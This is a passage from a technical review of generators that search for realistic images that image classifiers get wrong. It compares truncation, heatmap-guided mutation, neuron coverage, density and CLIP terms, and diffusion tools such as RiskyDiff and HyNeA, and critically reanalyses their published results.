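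This looks like the overshooting in the one-dimensional example. The fall from 15 to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if no seed had given a confirmed failure in both runs, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. However, this is the largest drop among 15 combinations of task and model, which makes it somewhat less surprising.

The diffusion model's confirmed failures fell only from 65 to 63 for pizzas and rose from 39 to 46 for teddy bears. One possible reason is that a pizza can change a great deal and still be a pizza, while a few altered strokes are enough to turn one digit into another. If so, the safe step size depends on how much a seed can change before its true class changes, and a tester can't determine that from the classifier's confidences.

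Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps speed up the search "without compromising input validity or label preservation". The results on house numbers show that this does not always hold. Across the 15 combinations, the larger step raised the number of confirmed failures in nine, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two. The share of raw failures that people confirmed fell in eight of the 15. The settings may also differ less than they appear to, because the step grows whenever a search stalls.

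### Truncation

Truncation comes closer to being a direct control for realism. Merabishvili and colleagues varied it in a StyleGAN2 generator while searching for classifier errors on handwritten digits, Fashion MNIST clothing images and CIFAR-10. In the formula *w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*), *w* is a latent code, *w̄* is the average code, and ψ is the fraction of the distance between them that truncation keeps. If the average is 0.2 in one dimension and the code is 1.2, ψ = 0.6 gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.8.

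Their main procedure works as follows:

1. The program renders a seed at ψ = 1 and checks that the classifier gives it the intended class, with enough confidence and a large enough lead over the runner-up.
2. It renders the same seed at the chosen ψ. This is the source image.
3. It picks the rival classes with the highest confidence and mixes a rival's latent code into the source's code, in selected layers only.
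4. A binary search finds the smallest amount of mixing that changes the prediction.
5. The program keeps the result only if it closely resembles the source image. The structural similarity has to reach 0.95, where 1 means identical, and a second limit applies to the difference in pixels.

The runs on digits continued until they had produced 25 such images, and the published results for every setting are out of 25. Two annotators then saw each image and the name of its intended class, but not the truncation level or the method. They answered yes or no to whether the image was a valid example of that class, and settled disagreements by discussion. The classifier's prediction had changed on all 25, so each image marked "yes" is a confirmed failure.

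In the table, diversity is the average LPIPS distance between pairs of accepted images, so higher values mean more variety.

| Setting | Digits: seeds | Confirmed of 25 | Diversity | CIFAR-10: seeds | Confirmed of 25 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 504 | 11 | 0.194 | 275 | 13 | 0.424 |
| ψ = 0.9 | 518 | 12 | 0.224 | 249 | 13 | 0.404 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 461 | 16 | 0.215 | 252 | 16 | 0.400 |
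| ψ = 0.7 | 549 | 14 | 0.190 | 249 | 15 | 0.406 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 0.152 | 158 | 17 | 0.383 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 448 | 17 | 0.143 | 118 | 16 | 0.338 |
| Adaptive | 161 | 15 | 0.252 | 255 | 13 | 0.421 |

Merabishvili and colleagues also report a "fault rate", which they define as the share of accepted images that the classifier gets wrong. That definition would give 100%, because the search keeps only errors. The figures they report are instead confirmed failures divided by seeds. For digits, these are 11/504 = 2.2% without truncation, 20/455 = 4.4% at ψ = 0.6 and 15/161 = 9.3% with the adaptive method.

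Truncation at ψ = 0.6 doubled the yield on digits, and at ψ = 0.5 it nearly tripled the yield on CIFAR-10, from 4.7% to 13.6%. The yield on digits rose because people accepted far more of the results, while the search needed about as many seeds as before. The yield on CIFAR-10 rose mainly because the search needed less than half as many seeds, though people also accepted a few more of the results.

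The higher acceptance on digits comes from truncation, which repairs many of the malformed source images. Step 5 keeps the failing image very close to its source, so if the source is a malformed 9, the failure will be one too. The search then finds the misclassification, so starting from a typical image need not reduce the number of failures, as in the one-dimensional example with short steps. This result doesn't carry over to a generator that samples at random without searching for failures.

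On CIFAR-10, the search needed fewer seeds as ψ fell, which is harder to explain. If typical images lay further from the learned boundary, fewer of them should change class within the similarity limit, and the search should have needed more seeds. Truncated sources may have passed the automatic checks more often. Merabishvili and colleagues don't report how many seeds failed those checks and how many passed but didn't change class within the limit, so the two effects can't be separated.

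Lowering ψ also reduced diversity, by 22% on digits at ψ = 0.6 and by 20% on CIFAR-10 at ψ = 0.5. Twenty similar failures may expose fewer separate weaknesses than eleven varied ones. For this reason, Merabishvili and colleagues did not go below 0.5. They judged the remaining variety adequate by looking at the images, but did not count how many distinct faults each set exposed.

### Salvaged seeds and the first change of class

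In the adaptive method, the program lowers ψ for each seed in small steps, from 1 towards 0.5, until the image passes the checks. Merabishvili and colleagues call a seed "salvaged" if its image fails at ψ = 1 but passes at a lower value. Of the 15 confirmed digits, 12 came from salvaged seeds.

A seed usually fails the first check because the classifier gets it wrong or is unsure about it, so it lies near or beyond the learned boundary. Truncating it just enough to pass leaves it close to the boundary on the correct side, and a little mixing then changes the prediction. The drop from 504 seeds to 161 fits the hard-boundary explanation, since failures were easy to find where the search began with borderline images.

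Merabishvili and colleagues don't report how many of the 25 images came from salvaged seeds, so their results don't show that salvaged seeds give better failures. If 20 did, people confirmed 12 of those 20, or 60%, the same rate as for the whole set. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive method made almost no difference, with 13 confirmed failures from 255 seeds compared with 13 from 275 without truncation.

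Merabishvili and colleagues measure human effort in seeds per valid failure and say that the adaptive method minimises it. But a program handles the seeds, and people look only at the 25 final images, so using fewer seeds saves computing time. Fixed truncation saves more of the annotators' time, because they had to inspect 1.25 images for each confirmed digit at ψ = 0.6, compared with 1.7 with the adaptive method.

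They also tried truncation without any mixing. The program starts from a correctly classified image and lowers ψ, which moves the image towards the average, until the prediction changes. People confirmed 19 of 25 failures on digits, from 499 seeds, 16 of 25 on CIFAR-10, from 266 seeds, and all 25 on clothing, from only 93 seeds.

That result seems to conflict with the idea that typical images are safe. The classifier may make errors in some regions in the middle of a class, or the result may come from how the generator computes *w̄*, which Merabishvili and colleagues describe only as the average latent code. If the average covers all classes, truncation moves a coat towards a blend of garments instead of a typical coat, and the image gets closer to other classes as ψ falls. Repeating the experiment with a separate average for each class would show which explanation is right.

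In the mixing experiments, truncation could only slightly increase the number of clothing images people accepted, because they accepted 23 of 25 without it. They accepted 24 or 25 at every fixed truncation level below 1.

Twenty-five images per setting are too few to support many firm conclusions. If truncation had no effect, the rise from 11 to 20 confirmed digits would occur by chance about 2% of the time, but that figure doesn't account for 20 being the best result among five truncation levels. The difference between 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5 could easily be chance, as could CIFAR-10's rise from 13 to 17. The number of seeds needed for 25 failures would vary by about a fifth from one run to the next. Its falls from 504 to 161 and from 275 to 118 are too large to be explained by that variation, so they are the firmest results in the study.

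Having only two annotators adds to the doubt. They knew the intended class, and a person who has just read "9" may accept a shape that others would call a 4, or one that could be either digit. The crowd workers in the study by Maryam and colleagues had to name the digit themselves, which is a stricter test, so the two studies' acceptance rates aren't comparable. The two annotators also discussed their disagreements until they agreed, so the final labels don't show how often they first differed.

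### Aiming the mutations

Weissl and colleagues criticise the search used by Maryam and colleagues for adding untargeted noise, which gives the tester little control over the result. The benefit of targeting changes is easier to test on drawings than on latent codes. DeepJanus edits control points at random, whereas *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses explanations of the classifier's decisions to guide those edits.

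XMutant first converts the digit to curves and computes a heatmap, which gives each pixel a value for its influence on the classifier's answer. It assigns every pixel to a nearby control point. A point's weight is the sum of *H*(*p*)/*d*(*p*) over its pixels, where *H*(*p*) is the heat of pixel *p* and *d*(*p*) is its distance from the point, or 1 if the distance is smaller. The program picks a control point at random, with heavier points more likely to come up, and moves it towards the centre of heat of its own pixels:

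*c* = ∑ *H*(*p*) *p* / ∑ *H*(*p*)

For two pixels at horizontal positions 10 and 15, with heat 0.8 and 0.2, the centre is at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11. The program redraws the digit, classifies it and repeats the process until the classifier makes an error or the budget runs out. It uses no fitness function, so it differs from random editing only in its guidance.

Chen and colleagues ran the variants on 1,977 correctly classified digits, with up to 1,000 edits for each. These are the shares of seeds that ended in a raw failure when the heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, a method that averages the classifier's gradients over several noisy copies of the image:

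| Choice of point | Direction of the edit | After 200 edits | After 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 15% | 70% |
| Heatmap | Random | 24% | 78% |
| Heatmap | Towards the centre of heat | 77% | 99% |

Choosing the direction of each edit helped far more than choosing the point, which helped only a little. Computing a heatmap for each edit added 87% to the running time. With that extra time counted, the fully guided version was 3.7 times as efficient as random editing over the first 100 edits, while the version with random directions was about as efficient as random editing.

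Ten people then judged a sample of 200 failures, labelling each image as a digit or "unrecognisable". For XMutant, the share of recognisable images settled at about 90%, and the share that kept their original label settled at about 70%. For random editing, both shares were lower and fell as the number of edits grew. XMutant therefore produced more failures, and a larger share of them kept their label. If the 70% share held across all its failures, XMutant would have about 1,370 label-preserving failures after 1,000 edits, and random editing would have fewer than 970.

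The likely reason is that a guided search needs fewer edits. Random shifts deform the image even when they don't bring it closer to an error, and after several hundred of them the digit may be hard to read. In this experiment, searching more efficiently also kept the images plausible.

Still, about 30% of XMutant's failures no longer matched their original label. The strokes that most influence the classifier are often the ones people use to recognize a digit, so moving them is a quick way to turn one digit into another. SelfOracle, which doesn't check the class, accepted about 95% of XMutant's failures.

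Chen and colleagues also compared XMutant with DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to the pixels. XMutant caused an error for 74% of seeds and DLFuzz for 60%, and XMutant's images lay closer to real digits in the feature space of a pretrained network. Nobody checked the labels of the DLFuzz images in this comparison, but in Riccio and Tonella's study people confirmed 98 of 100 digit failures from DLFuzz. DLFuzz at that rate would have real failures for about 59% of seeds, compared with about 52% for XMutant. This calculation is rough because the classifiers and seeds differed between the studies, but it shows that unrealistic edits can still produce more confirmed failures if they rarely change the true class.

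### Rewarding neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds some threshold during a set of tests. DeepXplore and DLFuzz reward images that increase it, assuming that this makes better tests. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested that assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by adding such a reward to two standard attacks and varying its weight.

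For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the program looks for a change δ to the image *x* that minimises

α *L*(*h*(*x* + δ), *y*) + ‖δ‖ + λ ∑ *D*(outₗ(*x* + δ), *U*)

The first term falls as the prediction of the classifier *h* moves away from the correct label *y*. The second is the largest change to any pixel. The sum runs over the chosen layers of the network, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a layer's activations and a uniform distribution *U*. Lowering this divergence spreads activity over more neurons. The weight λ was either 0, which leaves the original attack unchanged, or a power of ten from 1 to 100,000. The other attack, projected gradient descent, used the same extra term.

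Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for six image classifiers and two networks that predict a steering angle. The average success rate of attacks was 65% without the coverage term, fell to 53% when the term's weight λ was 1, and kept falling to 35% at λ = 100,000. Coverage did not correlate consistently with the success rate. Of 64 correlations, 33 were negative, and only two were both positive and strong.

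The images did not become more natural as coverage increased. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness with two statistics from research on generative models. The Inception Score is high when a network confidently assigns each image to one class and the set contains many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of generated and original images, and lower values mean a closer match. They excluded handwritten digits because these measures suit natural scenes. Only one of the 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness linked higher coverage to clearly more natural images, and 44 linked it to less natural ones.

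Their claim that higher coverage invariably worsened the FID is too strong, since 8 of the 32 correlations in their table have the opposite sign. The measurements are also rough. FID requires estimating the spread of a very large number of features, and 100 images are few for such an estimate. The Inception Score falls when a suite contains fewer classes, even if each image looks fine. No people rated the images or checked their labels, so the success rates may include failures on images with wrong labels.

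On average, the inputs in this experiment caused fewer failures and were also less natural, so there was no trade-off between the two. Some of the drop in failures is expected, because any added term competes with the one that produces errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their finding as a lack of correlation and don't claim that coverage is useless.

They did find one way that coverage misleads a search. They took 300 correctly classified images, 30 of each digit, and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, and the classifier now labelled 45% of the images as 8s. Unaltered 8s already activate the most neurons, so pushing other digits towards 8 was an easy way to raise coverage. At least a third of the images became raw failures in which another digit was classified as an 8.

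Researchers remain interested in such measures, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) critically review a newer coverage criterion that accounts for layers and the distribution of activations. Harel-Canada and colleagues recommend that the search pursue naturalness and a balanced spread of predictions while it looks for errors.

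## Generators that pursue failure and realism together

Most tools that pursue naturalness and errors in the same search give each candidate image *x* a failure score *F*(*x*) and a realism score *N*(*x*), and look for the image that maximises

*F*(*x*) + λ*N*(*x*)

where the weight λ sets how much realism counts.

If the search always finds the maximum, raising λ can't improve both scores. Suppose image *a* wins at weight λ₁ and image *b* wins at a higher weight λ₂. Then

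*F*(*a*) + λ₁*N*(*a*) ≥ *F*(*b*) + λ₁*N*(*b*)

*F*(*b*) + λ₂*N*(*b*) ≥ *F*(*a*) + λ₂*N*(*a*)

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(*N*(*b*) − *N*(*a*)) ≥ 0, so *b*'s realism score is at least as high as *a*'s. The upper inequality then shows that *b*'s failure score is no higher than *a*'s. Changing the weight λ therefore can't improve both of the tool's own scores at once.

A realism term may still help the tester. Real searches rarely find the highest possible failure score, so adding the term can lead them to images that score better on both failure and realism. The tester also wants confirmed failures rather than a high failure score, and confirmed failures can increase while raw failures fall.

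### A density term in DeepXplore

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) first measured how often existing tools generate inputs outside the training distribution, in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic (which computes inputs that activate chosen neurons) on four classifiers of handwritten digits and four of house numbers. They then scored every test with a variational autoencoder trained on the same data, and on average 42% of the tests fell below its validity threshold.

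They then added the autoencoder's rating to DeepXplore's objective:

new objective = DeepXplore's objective + λ*p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the reconstruction probability, which is high when the autoencoder can reproduce the image well. The program follows the gradient of the sum for up to 30 steps per seed. It accepts an image if the tested networks disagree about it and *p*(*x*) is above the threshold; otherwise it continues. The original DeepXplore used the same seeds, step limit and final filter. The counts below are totals across each dataset's four classifiers, with 200 seeds per classifier.

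| Dataset | Objective | Steps taken | Steps with a disagreement | Accepted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Original | 23,001 | 5,606 | 36 |
| Handwritten digits | With density term | 19,922 | 1,547 | 191 |
| House numbers | Original | 21,785 | 633 | 85 |
| House numbers | With density term | 20,880 | 303 | 141 |

The number of accepted tests rose by about as much as Dola and colleagues report, 5.6 times for digits and 1.6 times for house numbers. Disagreements, the raw failures here, fell by 72% for digits and 52% for house numbers, partly because the search stops once it has an acceptable test. Early stopping can't explain the whole drop for digits, because even if all 3,079 steps saved had produced a disagreement, the total would have been 4,626, still well below the original 5,606. For house numbers, the 905 steps saved could account for the entire drop.

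The density term considerably reduced the number of raw failures found on digits, but it clearly increased the number of accepted tests. The average time per accepted test also fell, from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, the same autoencoder guided the search and judged the results, so the search would naturally do well on this measure. Dola and colleagues also chose λ by trying a range of values and keeping the best.

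The 42% is a poor estimate of how many tests a person would find unreadable. Riccio and Tonella tested the same autoencoder, under the name DAIV, and it rejected many digits that people could read. Dola and colleagues also tried another generative model, PixelCNN++, as the validator, and it rejected every digit from DLFuzz, including those made for a classifier where the autoencoder had rejected fewer than 1%. Some of the disagreements that the new objective avoided may therefore have been real mistakes on legible digits.

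The density term also takes no account of the class, so only DeepXplore's other networks work against a change of label.

### A limit in place of a penalty

A tester can instead limit how far the search may go and let it maximise error within that limit. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) does this for a classifier of 43 German traffic signs. The generator is a conditional autoencoder, whose decoder takes the intended class and a latent code of 16 numbers. The program draws each number at random between −*s* and *s*, so a small *s* gives typical signs. It then follows the gradient of the classifier's loss for 20 steps, keeping each number within ε of its starting value. The table gives the percentage of images the classifier got wrong.

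| Starting range *s* | No search | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 65% | 86% |
| 1 | 8% | 48% | 76% | 91% |
| 2 | 33% | 72% | 89% | 97% |

Without a search, typical starting points yielded no failures and unusual ones yielded many. The widest search narrowed the gap to 86% for typical starting points and 97% for unusual ones. This agrees with the theory that failures can be rare among typical images but still reachable by searching from them.

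The distances are still sizeable. A change of 0.5 in all 16 numbers moves the code by 0.5 × √16 = 2, half the typical length of a standard normal code of that size. The 65% in the top row also represents only 28 of 43 signs, because with *s* = 0 every run for a class starts from the same code and follows the same path. Nobody checked whether the failing images still showed the intended sign, and Speth and colleagues note that codes far from the centre can decode into unrealistic images.

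### RiskyDiff

*Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) introduces RiskyDiff, which includes a term for the intended class that the density-based approach lacks. This term uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each network outputs a list of numbers called an embedding, and the dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding is usually high when the image fits the text. RiskyDiff's diffusion model, Stable-unCLIP, takes both kinds of embedding as guidance.

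To make a picture of a cat that the classifier gets wrong, the program goes through these steps:

1. It computes the embeddings of the labelled validation images and records which ones the classifier gets wrong. From these it trains a small network to predict errors.
2. It calculates the mean and variance of each number in the cat images' embeddings, and draws new embeddings from a normal distribution with those values. It keeps drawing until the error predictor expects a mistake.
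3. It gives the diffusion model this image embedding and the embedding of the word "cat", and starts from pure noise.
4. At each denoising step it estimates what the finished picture *x̂* will look like and computes the score *Ŝ* = ℓ(*f*(*x̂*), *y*) + λ *h*(*x̂*)·*t*. Here ℓ is the loss of the classifier *f* for the intended class *y*, *h*(*x̂*) is the picture's embedding and *t* is the embedding of the class name.
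5. It changes the model's noise estimate *ε* to *ε* − *s*√(1 − *ᾱ*) ∇*Ŝ*/‖∇*Ŝ*‖, which pushes the next version of the picture towards a higher score. The factor √(1 − *ᾱ*) shrinks as the picture gets cleaner, and *s* sets the strength of the push.

Dividing the gradient by its own length means that λ changes the direction of each step but not its size. Using more of a step to cause an error therefore leaves less for making the image look like a cat, and vice versa, unless the same change does both.

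Yu and colleagues compared RiskyDiff with AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff, two earlier diffusion methods that rely on the class label alone to keep the image in its class. These are the shares of images that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong.

| Dataset | RiskyDiff | AdvDiffuser | AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 71.5% | 65.1% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 78.5% | 77.3% | 44.1% |
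| PACS (seven classes in several artistic styles) | 56.9% | 31.2% | 16.4% |
| NICO++ (60 classes in varied settings) | 40.2% | 38.6% | 16.5% |

RiskyDiff also came first with the other three classifiers on every dataset, sometimes by less than a percentage point. The ImageNet figures are based on 20,000 images per method. Yu and colleagues wrote their own version of AdvDiffuser because its code was not public.

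All of these are raw failures, and the evidence that the images kept their class is indirect. Yu and colleagues show images of cats from the two rival tools that look more like tigers, and they infer that RiskyDiff's labels are better from the accuracy of classifiers retrained on the images. They also report the FID between the generated images and real images that the classifier gets wrong, which on ImageNet was 12.4 for RiskyDiff, 27.1 for AdvDiffuser and 15.7 for AdvDiff (lower is better). But FID compares whole sets of images without their labels, so it would not change if a tool drew tigers for "cat" and cats for "tiger". RiskyDiff also has an advantage on this measure because it picks embeddings that resemble known errors.

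RiskyDiff's images made to fool ResNet-50 on ImageNet also fooled another classifier, DenseNet-121, 42.6% of the time, compared with 32.9% for AdvDiffuser. Yu and colleagues count this as a strength, but it could also reflect wrong labels, since a tiger labelled "cat" would register as an error with any good classifier. At least 71.5% − 42.6% = 28.9% of RiskyDiff's images must have fooled ResNet-50 while DenseNet-121 gave the intended class, which suggests that their labels are plausible. These images make up 40% of RiskyDiff's raw failures, and the same subtraction gives 49% for AdvDiffuser. Because these are only minimums, they can't rank the two tools, but they give no sign that RiskyDiff's labels are better.

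### Turning up the conformity term

The most direct evidence on the trade-off comes from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues changed only λ, on NICO++ with ResNet-50.

| Weight λ of the class-name term | Error rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.3% | 19.7 |
| 0.00001 | 42.0% | 18.6 |
| 0.0001 (default) | 40.2% | 17.5 |
| 0.001 | 36.3% | 17.3 |
| 0.01 | 27.5% | 17.3 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 17.2 |

Raising the term's weight to the default improves FID by 2.2, while the error rate falls by about one percentage point, which could be chance. Raising it further lowers the error rate steeply but hardly changes FID. RiskyDiff's lead over AdvDiffuser depends on the weight, since at λ = 0.001 its error rate would be below AdvDiffuser's 38.6%.

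FID can't show which weight is best, because it could stay the same while the labels improve. The highest weight would give more confirmed failures than λ = 0 only if people confirmed a share of its raw failures more than 2.6 times as large, which is possible only if they confirmed less than 39% at λ = 0. The default weight would need a much smaller increase. If people confirmed 50% of the failures at λ = 0, a rise to 51.4% would make up for the default weight's lower error rate. A few hundred human labels at each weight would probably show which is best.

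Yu and colleagues also varied *s*, the strength of the push. Raising it from 10 to 50 raised the error rate from 40.2% to 73.8% and worsened FID from 17.5 to 20.3. On inspection, they found many more images that had lost their class once *s* passed 20. Even so, setting *s* to 50 would produce more confirmed failures per image than setting it to 10, unless the share of failures that people confirmed fell by nearly half. A tester who pays people to check failures might still prefer the lower setting.

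### CLIP scores in place of human labels

RiskyDiff uses CLIP to choose the image embedding, guide the diffusion model and score the result, so a weakness in CLIP would affect all three steps. Maximising a score also tends to expose its flaws. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) steered a diffusion model with the gradient of a CLIP score, much as RiskyDiff does, and compared this with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of the prompt without an outside scorer. Steering with CLIP raised the CLIP score, but people preferred the images from classifier-free guidance for both realism and match to the caption. Nichol and colleagues suspected that steering had produced adversarial examples for CLIP.

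CLIP can also be unreliable on images that nobody has optimised against it. *EquiSteer* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, compares several ways of labelling generated pictures of people. CLIP's choice among five racial categories matched a human annotator's on about 50% to 55% of images. Two people's labels matched on about 79%, and those of OpenAI's GPT-4o matched one of the two people's on 95%. Animals may be easier for CLIP to recognise, but a generator that looks for errors often pushes images towards a similar class, where fine distinctions matter.

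RiskyDiff's term rewards similarity to the intended class name and ignores all other class names. Suppose a picture meant to show a cat scores 0.27 for "cat" and 0.31 for "tiger". The term would reward a change that raises these scores to 0.28 and 0.33, even though the gap in favour of "tiger" has grown. Subtracting the highest score for any other class would avoid this, but it would also penalise the borderline images that a tester may want most.

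It is safer to confirm failures with a separate judge that the search never optimises against. In VLTest, by Duan and colleagues, the judge is a vision-language model that is given the seed, its known answer and the altered input. It labels the answer as preserved or changed, labels the input as invalid, or abstains. It isn't given the tested model's output, so that output can't influence the label. A CLIP score can help steer the search, but it is a weak basis for confirming a failure because it has no natural threshold for when an image stops showing the original object.

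### Adapting the generator to one image

HyNeA, the diffusion tool by Weissl and colleagues, relies on a frozen diffusion model to keep the generated image plausible and on closeness to an original image to preserve its class. It has no density term or class-name term.

The program first generates an image of the desired class from noise and checks that the classifier recognises it. It then attaches an auxiliary network, which starts as a copy of parts of the diffusion model and receives the classifier's output as a control signal. The connecting layers begin with weights of zero, so at first the auxiliary network has no effect. The program trains this network for that one image, minimising

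*L* = ‖*A* − *B*‖ + (−*ŷ*ₜ + log ∑ exp *ŷ*꜀)

where *A* is the original image and *B* the current one. The first term is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels. The bracket is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the classifier's output *ŷ* favours a chosen wrong class *t*. Each update follows the gradient back through the classifier and all the denoising steps. The process ends when the classifier makes an error, or after 2,500 updates, and the program trains afresh for the next image.

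Weissl and colleagues gave the distance and cross-entropy terms equal weight, but the terms' relative influence still depends on the size of the image. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Changing each by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a distance of about 4.4, whereas the cross-entropy is 0.69 when the classifier gives the wrong class a confidence of 50%. The researchers never varied the weights, so their results don't show how many fewer failures the method would find if distance had more weight.

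### HyNeA's images in front of people

Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry and with the diffusion version of Maryam and colleagues' latent genetic search, now called GIFTbench. They replaced Mimicry's objectives with HyNeA's loss. The raw failure rates in the table below cover three ImageNet classifiers. The other columns come from Weissl and colleagues' survey, in which respondents knew the intended class.

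| Tool | Raw failures | Class present | Realism (0 to 1) | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| Mimicry | 82% to 95% | 0.29 | 0.39 | 7.5% |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 0.46 | 0.44 | 7.5% |

The published averages and standard deviations match a scoring in which "unsure" counts as half a "yes". If that was the scoring, 77.5% of the answers about HyNeA's images were a clear "yes", compared with 42.5% for GIFTbench and 25% for Mimicry. Since every HyNeA image had fooled the classifier, most of its raw failures would count as confirmed. HyNeA had the best scores for failures, realism and labels.

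The survey was small, however, with only twenty usable responses and only fair agreement among respondents. Each person saw one of two sets of images, with one picture per tool and class. GIFTbench images were available for only two classes, pizza and teddy bear, so its scores rest on four pictures, while HyNeA's rest on twenty pictures from ten classes. The difference between their scores is statistically significant, but it may not hold for new images. In the 2024 benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, crowd workers had to choose the class themselves, which is harder, yet they confirmed 109 of 160 failures (68%) from the diffusion model on the same two classes at the larger step size. HyNeA's real advantage in labels may therefore be much smaller than it appeared in the survey.

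Respondents never rated the images from before the adaptation, so HyNeA's realism score of 0.75 is hard to interpret. The search may have made some excellent images less realistic, or the diffusion model's ordinary output might have scored about the same. The tools also used different generative models on ImageNet, and HyNeA's was one of the newest.

Weissl and colleagues suggest that GIFTbench's images deteriorate because adding noise in every round spreads the codes more widely than the standard normal distribution a diffusion model is designed for. In their simulation, a code was more likely than not to lie outside the expected range after 28 rounds, the average for ImageNet. The fitness function doesn't penalise bad pictures, so the search can exploit such codes.

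Their formula treats the step size δ as the variance of the noise, though, while Maryam and colleagues define it as the standard deviation. With δ = 0.008, 28 rounds would raise the variance of the code by 0.22 if δ is the variance and by 0.002 if it is the standard deviation. For a code of 16,384 numbers, a common size for Stable Diffusion, the limit in the simulation corresponds to a rise of about 0.026. Ordinary steps would stay within that limit on Maryam and colleagues' definition, but five stalled rounds in a row, each doubling δ, would be enough to exceed it.

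### Paying in computing time

The average costs per image on ImageNet, with a WideResNet classifier, were as follows.

| Tool | Seconds | Images classified | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 94 | 25 | 858 |
| Mimicry | 109 | 2,498 | 3,739 |
| GIFTbench | 206 | 700 | 7,387 |

Dividing the time by the share of clear "yes" answers gives about two minutes per confirmed failure for HyNeA and eight for GIFTbench. With the 68% from the earlier benchmark, GIFTbench would take five minutes. Mimicry takes at least seven, since some of its recognisable images did not fool the classifier.

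HyNeA needs so few classifications because it uses gradients to determine how to change the image. This requires access to the classifier's internals, whereas the other two tools need only its outputs. It also takes a lot of memory, and the running time varies widely between images, with a standard deviation of 99 seconds. On photographs of faces, HyNeA took 221 seconds per image, while Mimicry, which has a much smaller generative model, took 52.

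The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the auxiliary network, involves the same trade-off. Weissl and colleagues tried nine schedules on ImageNet, with 20 images for each. Small rates gave more realistic images but took up to 20 minutes per image. Large rates cut the time to below about 200 seconds but visibly damaged the images. Setting the minimum rate below 10⁻⁶ brought little further improvement. Because the search normally continues until the classifier errs, asking for more realism mainly makes the search longer and loses few raw failures. Within a fixed number of hours, however, a tester will still find fewer failures.

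The HyNeA study used FID to choose rates for other datasets without surveys. Across the schedules, FID had a rank correlation of 0.82 with human realism ratings. This correlation supports using FID to tune HyNeA, but it doesn't show that FID can compare different tools or detect a change of class.

### Faces and street scenes

Labels are most doubtful on tasks where no human judged them. On one such task, the classifier predicts attributes such as glasses or a smile in photographs of faces. HyNeA reversed the targeted prediction every time, compared with 47% of the time for GIFTbench and 1% for Mimicry. But Weissl and colleagues mention as an advantage that HyNeA can add or remove an attribute, with the classifier as the oracle. If HyNeA adds glasses to a face, the classifier is right to predict glasses, and the image is not a failure.

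The street scenes provide the fairest comparison of search methods, because HyNeA and GIFTbench used the same diffusion model. HyNeA's gradient search changed all of the detections it targeted, while GIFTbench changed 72%. HyNeA's images also stayed closer to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.74 compared with 0.61. However, HyNeA could have changed some detections by erasing the object, in which case the detector would be correct to stop reporting it. The similarity score might barely change even then, because an object such as a distant stop sign covers very little of a street scene.

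## Measurements of hard and ambiguous inputs

According to the hard-boundary explanation, realistic generators find few failures because most of their images lie far from any class border. If this is right, their images should be easier to classify than real photographs, and any hard ones should be hard because they resemble another class, not because they have wrong labels or look bad. Several studies have measured parts of this, but for other purposes, such as producing better training data or building benchmarks, so their measures rarely fit the question exactly.

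### Synthetic images compared with real ones

Yamaguchi and Fukuda added noise to real CIFAR-10 photographs, then removed it with a diffusion model trained on the same dataset. They varied the number of noise steps from 0 (the original photograph) to 100 (a fully synthetic image). As the number of steps rose, the output entropy of a classifier trained on the real photographs fell, meaning that the classifier became more confident. In a plot of the classifier's internal features, the synthetic images clustered in the middle of the real distribution and covered its outer edges poorly.

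These images were also realistic by one demanding test. A network trained to separate real pixels from synthetic ones was right 56% of the time on them, when guessing would give 50%, and 90% of the time on images from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network.

But entropy measures confidence, and a classifier can be confidently wrong. Yamaguchi and Fukuda give no error rate for the synthetic images. They report accuracy on real photographs, which falls from 89.5% for classifiers trained on real images to 84.2% for those trained on synthetic ones. That drop fits the idea that the synthetic set lacks unusual examples, but it doesn't measure how hard the synthetic images are.

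Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Synthesis with Difficulty Controlled Diffusion Model*, come closer to an error rate. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and scored each generated image by

difficulty = 1 − *c*

where *c* is a classifier's confidence in the intended class. About 80% of the images scored below 0.1, and about 16% fell in the middle range, from 0.1 to 0.5. A classifier that gives the intended class more than half of its confidence must get the image right, so only the remaining 4% or so could be raw failures. A classifier trained in the same way got 7% of the real test images wrong. These percentages are rough, but they suggest that the generated images were easier than real ones.

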